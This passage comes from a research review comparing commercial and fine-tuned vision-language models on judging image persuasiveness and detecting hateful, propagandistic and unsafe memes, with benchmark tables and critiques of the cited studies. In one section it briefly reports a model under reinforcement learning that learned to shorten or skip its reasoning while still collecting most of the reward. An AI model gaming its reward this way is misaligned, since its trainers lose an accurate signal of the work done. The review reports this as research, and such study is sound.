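The main colour was one of the three suitable colours in 53% of the persuasive pictures and 38% of the unpersuasive ones. GPT-5's answers followed a similar pattern, with 48% for the pictures it judged persuasive and 36% for those it judged unpersuasive. Its false alarms had no clear link to colour match but a much clearer link to content, which Park and Kim measured with odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of an outcome double when a feature is present, and 1 means no difference.

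| Feature present | People found it persuasive | GPT-5 said yes | GPT-5 said yes to an unpersuasive picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key object | 3.36 | 2.87 | 2.18 |
| Person | 1.25 (not significant) | 1.56 | 1.72 |
| Readable text | 0.60 | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.19 (not significant) |

A key object is a reasonable clue that a picture is persuasive, since human raters also preferred pictures that had one. But GPT-5 was also more likely to approve an unpersuasive picture if it had a key object. The odds ratios imply that it wrongly approved about 54% of unpersuasive pictures with a key object and 35% of those without, ignoring overlap with the other two features. GPT-5 also favoured pictures that showed people, although this made no significant difference to the human ratings.

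Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in the explanations of open models and call it a "message-relevance shortcut". In one example, the message is "Make coffee at home" and the picture shows a well-equipped kitchen. The model classifies the picture as persuasive because it contains a coffee machine, but the label is "unpersuasive". The four raters gave this picture 4, 9, 5 and 3, so one of them found it very persuasive. Park and Kim's stricter selection would have excluded it.

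These links are correlations, so removing the coffee machine might not change the answer. Raters scored how much a picture motivated them, and someone who dislikes exercise may give a perfect picture of squats a 1. A model that approves the picture may seem to be taking a shortcut when it has judged the illustration correctly but misjudged the audience. Comparing persuasive and unpersuasive pictures for the same message would help separate these two errors, because the audience's attitude to the behaviour would be the same for both pictures.

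The nine features also contain information that GPT-5's answer lacks. A logistic regression trained on the features alone had an AUC of 71.8%, and combining them with GPT-5's answer raised the AUC from 78.8% for the answer alone to 85.1%. GPT-5 either doesn't detect some of these features or doesn't weigh them as people do.

### Prompts that warn the model

Park and Kim then tried to correct the bias by changing the prompt. In one group of experiments, they added a note about a visual factor and told the model to treat it as supporting evidence whose value depends on the message. In others, they listed the key objects that software had detected, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or did both. In a further prompt, they told the model to find key objects, compare them with the message and then decide, in that order.

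| Prompt for GPT-5 | Hits (of 178) | False alarms (of 384) | F1, "persuasive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 176 | 169 | 0.673 |
| Note about people | 174 | 150 | 0.693 |
| Note about key objects | 175 | 165 | 0.676 |
| Note about text | 178 | 195 | 0.646 |
| All nine notes | 171 | 162 | 0.669 |
| List of detected key objects | 161 | 152 | 0.656 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 169 | 159 | 0.668 |
| Fixed chain | 175 | 191 | 0.643 |
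| Step-by-step reasoning and list of key objects | 168 | 194 | 0.622 |

Averaged over the four models, each of the nine notes reduced false alarms by between 4 and 9 percentage points. Only the notes about people, key objects and whether attention falls near the thirds of the picture reduced GPT-5's false alarms. The other six increased its false alarms and lowered its F1. Differences of a few pictures could easily be due to chance, but the note about people removed 19 false alarms and lost two hits.

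That note is also the most sceptically worded of the nine. It tells the model to treat people as neutral by default and "not assume that including people automatically increases persuasiveness." The note about text has no such warning. The improvement may therefore come from making the model more likely to answer no in general, and a prompt that only asked for stricter judgement would have been a useful comparison. Giving the model all nine notes at once reduced the average false-alarm rate by only one point.

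Step-by-step prompting had mixed effects. F1 rose by 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.3 for GPT-5-mini, changed little for GPT-5 and fell by 6 for Gemma 3. Adding the list of detected objects to the step-by-step prompt gave GPT-5 its worst result in the table, probably because the list made the model rely even more on the cue it already overused.

GPT-5 can reason internally before it answers. Park and Kim set this reasoning to "minimal" for most of these tests but to "medium" for the fixed chain, and false alarms rose from 169 to 191. Because both the prompt and the setting changed, the result doesn't show how more internal reasoning would affect answers to the original question.

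### Removing parts of an explanation

Park and Kim also tried to locate the point at which the models' judgement fails. They asked each model to explain how every detected key object affected the picture's persuasiveness, and GPT-5 divided the explanations into three parts. An invented explanation for the coffee picture would divide like this:

1. **Identifying the object:** "A coffee machine stands on the counter."
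2. **Linking it to the message:** "It shows how easy it is to make coffee at home."
3. **Reaching a verdict:** "This makes the picture persuasive."

The researchers gave the explanation back to the model with the picture and the original question, then removed one or two parts and asked again. Human checkers approved 92% of the divisions into parts, and the researchers dropped the rest.

Removing any two parts changed more than a tenth of the answers. Removing the verdict alone tended to lower accuracy, while removing both the object and its link to the message raised accuracy in all four models. The link seemed to be the most harmful part, because removing it, alone or with the object, often reduced false alarms the most. Reordering the parts made little difference. Park and Kim conclude that the models can find relevant objects but do not reliably judge whether those objects make the message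 more convincing.

The experiment supports conclusions only about how the models respond to written explanations, because an explanation in the prompt is new input and the model may have reached its original answer in some other way. Most of the models' errors also come from answering yes when they should answer no, so deleting almost any sentence that supports a yes could improve accuracy by making them more cautious. Deleting sentences that support a yes just as strongly but have nothing to do with the object would test this.

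Changing the picture is a more direct test. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 turn each explanation into an editing instruction, used an image editor to weaken the evidence it cited, and measured whether the tested model became less confident in its answer. People judged that about three quarters of the edits had the intended effect. Lee and colleagues tested only open models.

Commercial models did check whether explanations described the pictures correctly. GPT-5 hardly agreed with human checkers, with a kappa of 0.145. The newer GPT-6 Astra reached 0.418, but it also had better instructions and five examples, so the scores don't show how much the model itself improved.

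### Advertisements and political images

A model's judgment can also depend on who appears in the image. In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) generated sets of advertisements meant to be identical except for the race or gender of the main person, and asked GPT-4o and two open models which of two versions was more persuasive. If race made no difference, each of the six racial groups would win about 17% of the time, but versions with a white person won 27% of GPT-4o's comparisons and no other group won more than 16%. When only gender differed, GPT-4o chose the version with a woman 55% of the time and the version with a man 33%.

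Aghazadeh and Kovashka did not ask people to make the same choices, so GPT-4o could be predicting the prejudices of a real audience. The editing may also have introduced small differences in quality. Even so, a campaign that used GPT-4o to choose between draft posters could end up with mostly white faces without anyone deciding that it should.

No published study appears to have tested whether commercial models can judge how persuasive political advertisements or campaign pictures are. The nearest studies ask other questions:

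- *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) used multimodal models on Instagram pictures from the 2021 German election, to identify leading candidates and count people.
- *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025) looked for persuasion in advertisements from the 2022 Australian election, but with a model trained on text.
- *Enhancing LLM-Based Text Classification in Political Science* (2024) classified the tone of advertisements from the 2018 American elections. The F1 was about 55% for attacks and 50% for advertisements that contrast two candidates.

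Results on everyday advice may not carry over to politics. Few people object to advice such as turning off the stove, but a political picture that appeals to one party's voters may repel the other's, so how persuasive it is depends on the audience. Park and Kim's selection would exclude most such pictures because the raters would disagree about them.

*ImageArg* (2022) is a better starting point for a political test. It contains tweets on subjects such as gun control, and annotators scored how persuasive each tweet's text was, first without its picture and then with it. Asking a commercial model for the same two scores would show whether it can distinguish pictures that strengthen a political argument from those that only show the same subject.

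## Do the results carry over to hate and other harmful images?

Commercial models miss many hateful memes, much as they miss many propagandistic ones. They detect most pornographic and violent images, but they don't always detect visible harm more easily than harm that depends on context.

### How the Hateful Memes dataset limits shortcuts

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook built the dataset described in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) so that models would need both the image and the text. Their example is the caption "love the way you smell today", which is friendly over a picture of roses and insulting over a picture of a skunk.

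The researchers started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and removed duplicates and images that were not memes. Annotators then discarded memes with nudity, calls to violence or slurs, since a slur shows that a meme is hateful even without the picture. They rebuilt the remaining memes using licensed stock photographs that kept the original meaning. For each hateful meme, they looked for a "benign confounder", a minimal change to the picture or the words that makes the meme harmless. The dataset has 10,000 memes, and annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each.

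Half of the test memes are hateful:

| Type of meme | Share of the test set |
|---|---|
| Hateful through the combination of picture and words | 40% |
| Hateful through the picture or the words alone | 10% |
| Harmless, made by replacing the picture | 20% |
| Harmless, made by replacing the words | 20% |
| Harmless, chosen at random | 10% |

This design makes it harder to rely on one input, but a model that did so could still score well above 50%. If every altered meme is in the same test set as its original, a model that uses only the text gets one meme wrong in each pair where only the picture differs. Those errors make up 20% of the test set, so its accuracy could in principle reach 80%. In practice, the text model that Kiela and colleagues trained reached 62.8%, their image models about 53% and their best combined model 69.5%.

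People who had not set the labels matched them 84.7% of the time. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) describes the entry that came third among 3,173 participants in Facebook's competition on the dataset, with 76.5% accuracy on a separate test set.

### GPT-4o and Gemini on three kinds of harmful meme

The 2025 paper *MIND* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on three datasets, Hateful Memes, HarM and MAMI. HarM contains memes about COVID-19, and MAMI contains memes about women, many of them misogynistic. The models received each meme and its text, with instructions to reason before answering "harmful" or "harmless" but no definition of harm.

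| Dataset | Harmful / harmless | Commonest label, accuracy | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, macro-F1 | Gemini, accuracy | Gemini, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarM | 124 / 230 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 0.603 | 66.1% | 0.642 |
| Hateful Memes | 250 / 250 | 50.0% | 68.8% | 0.683 | 60.2% | 0.589 |
| MAMI | 500 / 500 | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.810 | 76.4% | 0.743 |

GPT-4o was about as accurate on Hateful Memes as the best model that Kiela and colleagues trained in 2020, and about 16 points less accurate than people. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o was tested on 500 memes, which matches the size of the dataset's development set, not its test set. The labels have also been public for years, so some of them may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

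The two models have similar accuracy on HarM but make different errors. Exact counts can be calculated from their scores, as for the ArAIEval memes. GPT-4o found 44 of the 124 harmful memes and wrongly flagged 35 harmless ones. Gemini found 76 but wrongly flagged 72. GPT-4o gave only nine more correct answers than a program that always answers "harmless", and Gemini gave four more.

On Hateful Memes, we can't tell from the averages whether GPT-4o more often missed hateful memes or raised false alarms. The averages are consistent with it finding 139 hateful memes and raising 45 false alarms, but also with it finding 205 and raising 111. Gemini's macro-F1 on MAMI must be wrong, because a model with 76.4% accuracy on two classes of equal size cannot have a macro-F1 below 0.750.

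#### From a single prompt to a debate

The MIND method uses several calls to the same model:

1. **Finding similar memes.** CLIP converts the memes into vectors, and software selects the three unlabelled memes most similar to the one in question.
2. **Writing rules.** The model goes through the three memes one at a time and keeps a list of up to five general rules about what makes such memes harmful. It then repeats this in reverse order, which gives a second list.
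3. **Reaching a verdict.** The model judges the original meme twice, once with each list. If the verdicts differ, a further call compares the two arguments and decides.

This takes eight or nine calls and, by the paper's estimate, about eight times the computation of a single prompt. For the open model LLaVA-1.5-13B, the method raised macro-F1 by 14.7 points on HarM, 7.7 on Hateful Memes and 13.3 on MAMI. The gains for Gemini were smaller, between 1.6 and 3.6 points of accuracy. On HarM, Gemini found 84 harmful memes with the method and 76 without it, with the same number of false alarms. The paper reports no results for the method with GPT-4o.

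Most of LLaVA's improvement seems to come from writing rules. When it wrote them from three random memes instead of the similar ones, its macro-F1 on HarM was still 0.609, compared with 0.505 for the original prompt and 0.652 for the full method. When it saw the similar memes but wrote no rules, it scored only 0.519. The rules are quite generic, for example that memes should not spread misinformation or mock a public health crisis.

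The evidence for the method has some weaknesses. The researchers chose the number of similar memes, and apparently the weights for comparing them, based on scores, which require labelled data. The reported macro-F1 for the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B with the method also exceeds its accuracy on both Hateful Memes and MAMI, which is impossible with two classes.

### Newer models still miss much of the hate

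GPT-5.5 again missed many harmful memes but flagged few harmless ones on MemeMind, a dataset for detecting harmful memes. *MemeLogos* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 77.9%, a precision of 87.0% and a recall of 57.4% without training examples. These figures imply that about 43% of the test memes are harmful and that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged only 6% or 7% of the rest. The smaller GPT-4o mini did worse in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where it found 51% of the hateful memes in a balanced test and wrongly flagged 23% of the others.

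The misses are more striking on the AHA-Memes test set of 1,000 Arabic memes. The counts below follow from the accuracy and recall that Kmainasi and colleagues report.

| Model | Hateful memes found (of 337) | False alarms (of 663) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 154 | 43 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 95 | 17 | 0.628 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, zero-shot | 35 | 4 | 0.499 |
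| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 221 | 87 | 0.768 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash found about a tenth of the hateful memes, and its macro-F1 was no better than random guessing. GPT-5 found 28%. Both were nearly always right when they flagged a meme, so they seem to label only the plainest cases "hateful". The fine-tuned model found 67 more hateful memes than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also wrongly flagged 44 more non-hateful ones, so part of its advantage comes from applying the label more readily.

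Disagreement among the annotators is unlikely to explain these misses. Their average kappa for whether a meme is hateful was 0.91, far above the agreement on propaganda in ArMeme.

### Four languages in the HASOC 2025 contest

HASOC is a series of contests on detecting hate speech and offensive content. The 2025 contest used memes in Bangla, Bodo, Gujarati and Hindi. Teams had to label each meme for sentiment, sarcasm, vulgarity and abuse, so the scores cover more than hate. The organisers supplied 5,101 memes for training, but only 378 were in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India.

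Hassan, Migaev and colleagues, in *Bridging Modalities for Hate Speech Detection in Memes*, compared prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash with training their own models. They chose Gemini after trying it, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on just 20 memes. They tested it with only the image and instructions, and also with ten labelled examples that had similar words or picture descriptions. They trained a model that joins a text encoder to an image encoder, as well as models that use only text. One of the text models also received an English translation of the meme's words and a description of the picture, both written by Gemini.

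| System, macro-F1 on the test set | Bangla | Bodo | Gujarati | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, zero-shot | 0.595 | 0.463 | 0.595 | 0.592 |
| Gemini, ten examples | 0.540 | 0.505 | 0.592 | 0.596 |
| Trained, image and text | 0.565 | 0.528 | 0.640 | 0.613 |
| Trained, text only | 0.595 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.639 |
| Trained, text with translation and description | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.658 | 0.650 |
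| Ensemble | 0.628 | 0.622 | 0.675 | 0.657 |

Zero-shot Gemini matched the trained text models in Bangla but scored five to nine points lower in the other languages. Its Bodo score was close to chance. If the scores are averages over the four tasks, random guessing in the right proportions would give about 0.458, because sentiment has three labels and the other tasks have two.

For each task in each language, the ensemble used the approach that had scored highest on validation data. It won in three of the four languages, and gained 3.3 points over zero-shot Gemini in Bangla, 15.9 in Bodo, 8.0 in Gujarati and 6.5 in Hindi. Much of this gain comes from training. The ensemble beat the best single system in each language by 0.8 to 4.8 points; those systems include a text model trained only on Bodo that scored 0.574. The ensemble's success shows that prompting and training had different strengths,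 but not that combining their answers on the same meme would help.

### Violent, sexual and other unsafe images

An image safety classifier, or guardrail, checks images for content such as nudity, violence and drug use. Developers often build one by fine-tuning a smaller model. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) presents a classifier built on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, and notes that many large general models are closed, expensive to run and not designed for safety tasks.

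In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with several fine-tuned classifiers, including their own SafeVision model, which they trained on about 525,000 images. The models had to assign each image to the right category, and the prompts included each benchmark's category definitions.

| Benchmark, accuracy | GPT-4o | SafeVision-8B | LLaVAGuard-34B | LlamaGuard3-11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
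| VisionHarm-T | 0.834 | 0.920 | 0.727 | 0.284 |
| VisionHarm-C | 0.758 | 0.913 | 0.545 | 0.475 |
| UnsafeBench | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.616 | 0.484 |
| LLaVAGuard | 0.658 | 0.795 | 0.688 | 0.214 |

GPT-4o beat LlamaGuard3 on all four benchmarks, and LLaVAGuard on all except the one LLaVAGuard's developers made. SafeVision beat GPT-4o on all four and took 0.3 seconds per image, compared with 5 for GPT-4o. But Xu and colleagues, who developed SafeVision, also built the two VisionHarm benchmarks. VisionHarm-T includes a harmful image only if four open models assigned it the same category. One of the four was InternVL2.5-8B, the model on which SafeVision-8B is based, so the test largely excludes harmful images that this model misjudges.

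*UnsafeBench* (2024) is a fairer comparison because another team collected its 10,000 images, both real and AI-generated, and had people label them. SafeVision led by 1.1 points there, compared with 15.5 on VisionHarm-C.

Xu and colleagues also used six image sets that each cover a single type of harm.

| Images of | GPT-4o | SafeVision-8B | LLaVAGuard-34B | Microsoft's Azure service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
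| Smoking | 0.937 | 0.970 | 0.911 | 0.000 |
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.921 | 0.883 |
| Violence | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Weapons | 0.828 | 0.989 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gunmen | 0.721 | 0.726 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Hanging | 0.717 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.648 |

*SafeVision* calls these scores accuracy, but they appear to measure recall. A classifier that never flags weapons would still be right about safe images, so it could score zero only if the test counted harmful images alone. The table therefore shows what share of the harmful images each model caught, but not how many safe images it would have wrongly flagged. The zeros also show how poorly a fine-tuned classifier can do on a category missing from its training. GPT-4o had no such gaps, although a commercial model can also score lower by refusing to assess an image.

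### Is harm easier to recognise when it is visible?

A natural explanation is that a model can detect a gun or a naked body from the image alone, but interpreting a hateful or propagandistic meme also requires knowledge of culture or politics. Comparing GPT-4o's results across tests reduces the effect of differences between models, although the tests used different prompts and model versions.

| Images | Harmful or propagandistic images found | Others wrongly flagged |
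|---|---|---|
| Smoking and sexual content | 93–94% | Not measured |
| Violence | 87% | Not measured |
| Weapons | 83% | Not measured |
| Misogynistic memes (MAMI) | About 81% | About 19% |
| Gunmen and hanging | 72% | Not measured |
| Propagandistic Arabic memes (ArAIEval) | 68% | 8% |
| Harmful COVID-19 memes (HarM) | 35% | 15% |

The explanation fits the top and bottom of the table but not the middle. GPT-4o found a larger share of misogynistic memes than of gunmen, even though a joke about women drivers, for example, contains nothing visibly harmful. With false alarms taken into account, it also separated propagandistic Arabic memes from ordinary ones about as well as misogynistic memes from harmless ones. Context alone therefore can't explain why it did so badly on the COVID-19 memes.

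Differences in how clearly the tests define harm may explain more. Xu and colleagues gave the models lists of things to look for. In VisionHarm-T, even "hate" has a list of symbols such as swastikas and Klan hoods, and "political" covers any picture of a politician, protest or ballot box. A model can apply these definitions without working out the intent behind an image. Models given the MIND prompt were asked only whether a meme was harmful, and in HarM even memes labelled "partially harmful" count as harmful. One meme with that label criticises a president, who had caught COVID-19, for not doing his job. Many people would call that ordinary political criticism, so a model that calls it harmless has not necessarily misunderstood it.

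Gu and colleagues provide some evidence that criteria matter. They used a model to extract 2,541 rules from labelled memes, each describing a recurring pattern and whether it is harmful. For each new meme, their system retrieves a few rules for each verdict and tells the model to weigh them against its first interpretation. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on MemeMind from 73.2% to 87.0%. The same rules raised it from 64.7% to 77.5% on PrideMM, a different dataset. The model's weights stayed the same, so its ability to see and read did not improve. However, the rules may have supplied cultural knowledge as well as a standard for judging. The gain also depended on how the model used the rules, as accuracy on MemeMind fell to 64.6% when the researchers replaced the step-by-step weighing with a standard way of using retrieved text.

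Individually examined errors show that missing knowledge is only one of the problems. Kmainasi and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations for hateful Arabic memes it had missed. The model had recognised the memes' templates and read the dialect correctly, but had treated sectarian, religious or misogynistic attacks as humour or satire. In an example from *MIND*, the open model LLaVA was given a meme that called Islam "a religion of peace" and said to stop criticising it, beside a picture of weapons. LLaVA missed the irony because it took the words at face value and failed to connect them with the picture.

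Researchers could separate these causes by asking the model factual questions about each meme it missed, such as who is in the picture, which group the caption refers to and what it implies about them. If the model answers correctly but still fails to flag the meme, it needs a clearer standard, while wrong answers suggest it needs more knowledge or better reasoning. Even a clear standard may not settle every case, because people in different countries disagree about which memes are harmful. Kmainasi and colleagues cite a study in which annotators from five countries agreed on meme labels only 74% of the time, and Americans and Indians only 67%.

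## Do small fine-tuned models still beat commercial ones?

Small fine-tuned models still usually beat zero-shot commercial models when the training and test memes come from the same collection. On memes from other collections, they lose most of that lead, and a commercial model with a good prompt can beat them.

### The same memes, two kinds of model

In June 2026, Kmainasi and colleagues published a comparison of models on the four-label ArMeme test set and 2,000 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, 750 of them hateful. They tested nine models zero-shot, and only GPT-4.1 was commercial. They also trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 4,007 Arabic or 8,500 English memes.

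| Model | ArMeme accuracy | ArMeme macro-F1 | Hateful Memes accuracy | Hateful Memes macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot (better of two prompts) | 69.7% | 0.350 | 74.1% | 0.719 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, classification head | 76.6% | 0.594 | 78.0% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 0.597 | 82.0% | 0.80 |
| The same, with extra training on unlabelled memes | 72.8% | 0.612 | 81.8% | 0.79 |
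| Always the commonest label | 65.8% | 0.198 | 62.5% | 0.385 |

On Hateful Memes, the model trained with reinforcement learning missed fewer hateful memes than GPT-4.1 and wrongly flagged fewer of the others. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 found about 460 of the 750 hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 230 of the other 1,250. The trained model found 547 and wrongly flagged 156, so the two models flagged about the same number in total.

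The much larger gap in macro-F1 on ArMeme again comes mostly from the small labels "not-meme" and "other". The best trained model's four F1 scores add up to 2.45 and GPT-4.1's to 1.40, and the two small labels account for between 0.64 and 0.92 of that difference. This fits the earlier two-label test, where GPT-4o tied with the best trained system. For the propaganda label, the trained model's F1 is about 0.49, and GPT-4.1's published averages imply an F1 of at most about 0.41. The trained model still missed 160 of the 275 propagandistic memes.

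Most of the trained scores come from a single run with one random seed. A second run would give somewhat different scores because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Kmainasi and colleagues tested many of the differences statistically by resampling the test memes, but this does not measure variation between training runs. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* repeated each training run with three seeds, and the F1 of most of its multimodal classifiers on COVID-19 memes had a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.2 points. The 1.8-point gap between the classification head and the best reinforcement-learning result on ArMeme could therefore be noise, but the lead over GPT-4.1 is too large for that.

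GPT-4.1 was also no longer new by June 2026. The same paper compared newer commercial models with MemePIVOT, a small classifier built on CLIP, on the 354 test memes of HarMeme, the COVID-19 dataset that *MIND* calls HarM. The counts below are calculated from the published scores, and MemePIVOT's are averages over three runs.

| Model | Harmful memes found (of 124) | False alarms (of 230) | Accuracy |
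|---|---|---|---|
| MemePIVOT, trained | about 109 | about 27 | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 107 | 42 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, zero-shot | 92 | 43 | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5, zero-shot | 39 | 23 | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero-shot | 31 | 19 | 68.4% |

Claude and the fine-tuned Qwen model raised almost the same number of false alarms, but Qwen found 15 more harmful memes.

Misogynistic memes are an exception. The best trained model in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached 79.9% accuracy on the MAMI dataset. GPT-4o scored 81.0% zero-shot in *MIND* and 86.4% in a later test with a different prompt. GPT-4o's understanding of misogyny may already match the annotators' labels well.

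### How Kmainasi and colleagues trained the small model

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on written answers, each containing the human label and GPT-4o's explanation of it. A fuller version added finer labels. For ArMeme, these were the persuasion techniques that GPT-4.1, Llama-4-Scout and Gemini 3 Pro listed. For Hateful Memes, they were human labels for the group attacked and the type of attack.

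The researchers then added reasoning traces to the training answers. They gave GPT-4.1 each meme with its text, the annotation guidelines and the correct labels, and asked it to write out an argument step by step. The small model learned to write similar steps before its label. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each training meme and a program gave each answer a reward, *R*. The correct label and the correct format counted most. The rest depended on the length of the reasoning and explanation, and on how closely the explanation resembled the reference. The program then compared each reward with the average for the same meme:

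*A* = (*R* − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more probable and those with a negative *A* less probable. If four of the 16 answers have the correct label and all 16 are otherwise equally good, the four correct answers get *A* = 1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58. If all 16 give the same label, the label reward has no effect, because no answer is better than the average.

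The table shows the macro-F1 after each addition.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | ArMeme | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|
| None, step-by-step prompt | 0.281 | 0.694 |
| Labels and explanations | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Finer labels added | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning traces added | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 0.597 | 0.80 |
| Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages | 0.332 | 0.75 |

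Reinforcement learning alone barely improved macro-F1 on ArMeme. An untrained model probably gives too few correct answers for the rare labels, which leaves little to reinforce. On ArMeme, the model also learned to shorten or omit its reasoning while still receiving most of the reward. To counter this, the researchers added a small reward for reasoning above a minimum length.

A further round of training used 2,000 unlabelled memes per dataset, chosen because the model's answers to them varied, with the majority answer as the label. This raised macro-F1 on ArMeme from 0.597 to 0.612, but on Hateful Memes it cut the share of hateful memes the model found from 73% to 64%. When a model already tends to answer "not hateful", rewarding its majority answer strengthens that tendency.

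Commercial models therefore helped train the small model that beat GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 had the correct labels when it wrote its traces, so the judgement about each meme still came from people. The help also wasn't essential, because Qwen3-VL-8B with a classification head learned from human labels alone and scored 0.594 on ArMeme, almost the same as the reinforcement-learning model before its extra round.

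### What the labels teach

Kmainasi and colleagues describe two Arabic memes that show the kind of labelling habit a model can learn from examples. In one, two wrestlers represent a private school's long shopping list and a state school's optional books. In the other, a young man in an American-flag headscarf tells his father that he is officially on his way, and the father, in traditional dress, wishes him a safe journey. Both memes joke about a social contrast, but the annotators labelled the first "not propaganda" and the second "propaganda". A reader with only a general definition could easily have reversed both labels.

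A model's estimate of how common each class is also affects its answers. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

odds after seeing the meme = odds before seeing it × strength of the evidence

About 24% of ArMeme images are propaganda, so the odds that a given image is propaganda are 0.24/0.76, or 0.32. Suppose a meme has features twice as common in propaganda as in other images. Its odds rise to 0.64, a probability of 39%, so a model that flags everything above 50% would not flag it. A model that used a base rate of 50% instead of 24% would put the probability at 67% and flag the same meme.

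A zero-shot model has no labelled examples to show how common each label is or where the annotators set the threshold. On HarMeme, where 124 memes were harmful, GPT-5.5 flagged 62, Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 and Claude 135 with the same prompt. A few hundred labelled examples could correct part of this error without any training. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* prompts the model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a meme is hateful. A researcher could use the labelled examples to choose the cut-off that gives the best balance of errors, but this would not teach the model which jokes the annotators count as propaganda.

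### Guidelines and examples in the prompt

If training mainly supplies conventions and a threshold, a commercial model should improve when the prompt supplies them. Rizwan, Swain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PEST* with labelled examples. For each test meme, their software found the most similar memes in the training set and added them to the prompt, each with its label, a caption and an explanation. Small helper models wrote the captions and some of the explanations.

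| GPT-4o, macro-F1 | Hateful Memes | MAMI |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.759 | 0.863 |
| Eight similar examples | 0.803 | 0.891 |

With eight examples, GPT-4o scored about the same on Hateful Memes as Kmainasi and colleagues' best model, although the test sets differ. It also beat every earlier system in the paper's comparison, but that comparison omits Mei and colleagues' best model, which was slightly more accurate (82.1% against GPT-4o's 80.3%). Removing the captions and explanations hardly changed the classification scores, so the improvement came mainly from the similar memes and their labels.

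The method saves the work of training a model, but it still needs a large collection of labelled memes. The software picked its eight examples from 8,370 labelled memes for Hateful Memes and from 10,000 for MAMI.

In *KID* (2026), examples also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's macro-F1 on HarMeme from 35.4% to 53.6%. This closed about 70% of the gap with a smaller model that reached 60.8% through ordinary fine-tuning. Small open models benefited much less. When Mei and colleagues gave Qwen2VL-7B four examples, its accuracy rose from 63.2% to 63.8% on Hateful Memes and from 64.1% to 67.2% on HarMeme. Adding more examples brought no steady improvement. Apparently, a model has to be fairly capable to infer a labelling rule from a few examples.

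The best test of written guidelines is *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which used 4,000 ordinary posts from the social media platform Bluesky, labelled by the platform's rules. Models received either short definitions of the labels or up to about 3,000 words of policy, including the reasons for the rules and the exceptions. Across the models, the detailed policy roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

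With the full policy in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts and GPT-5.6 reached 0.41. With ten typical examples per label instead of the policy, they scored 0.59 and 0.42. The examples worked about as well as the policy but cost about three times as much, because they added many posts and images to the prompt. Only about 25 of the random posts violated the policy, so a few decisions could shift these scores noticeably.

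The choice of examples also mattered. When the researchers used the moderated posts most similar to the post under review, the models flagged too many posts and scored worse than with typical examples. Rizwan and colleagues had success with similar memes, possibly because some of those memes were harmless. In the Bluesky test, the platform had moderated all the similar posts, and the ten safe posts in the prompt came from a separate collection.

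No published study appears to have given a commercial model the full ArMeme guidelines and scored it on the ArMeme test. The results for hate suggest that labelled examples would close much of the gap. Such examples might help even more with the labels "not-meme" and "other", where GPT-4.1 lost most of its points and the annotators' rules are fairly simple to state.

### Away from the training data

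A fine-tuned model can also learn patterns specific to its training set. It may associate harm with a politician, meme template or slogan that is common in one collection and absent from the next. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, so their scores don't show how well either model would do on memes unlike those it was trained on.

Mei and colleagues tested this directly on six datasets. For the "other dataset" column below, they trained the model on Hateful Memes, or on HarMeme when the test set was Hateful Memes. Harm-P and MultiOFF contain memes about American politics, and PrideMM contains memes about LGBTQ+ people.

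| Test memes, accuracy | Qwen2VL-7B trained on the same dataset | Qwen2VL-7B trained on the other dataset | GPT-4o, zero-shot | Other dataset, plus labelled neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 78.6% | 64.1% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| HarMeme | 85.9% | 55.2% | 67.2% | 81.7% |
| MAMI | 72.4% | 61.9% | 62.9% | 75.6% |
| Harm-P | 85.9% | 54.7% | 52.4% | 64.5% |
| MultiOFF | 67.8% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 63.8% |
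| PrideMM | 75.1% | 64.5% | 58.0% | 69.3% |
| Average | 77.6% | 60.6% | 61.4% | 70.7% |

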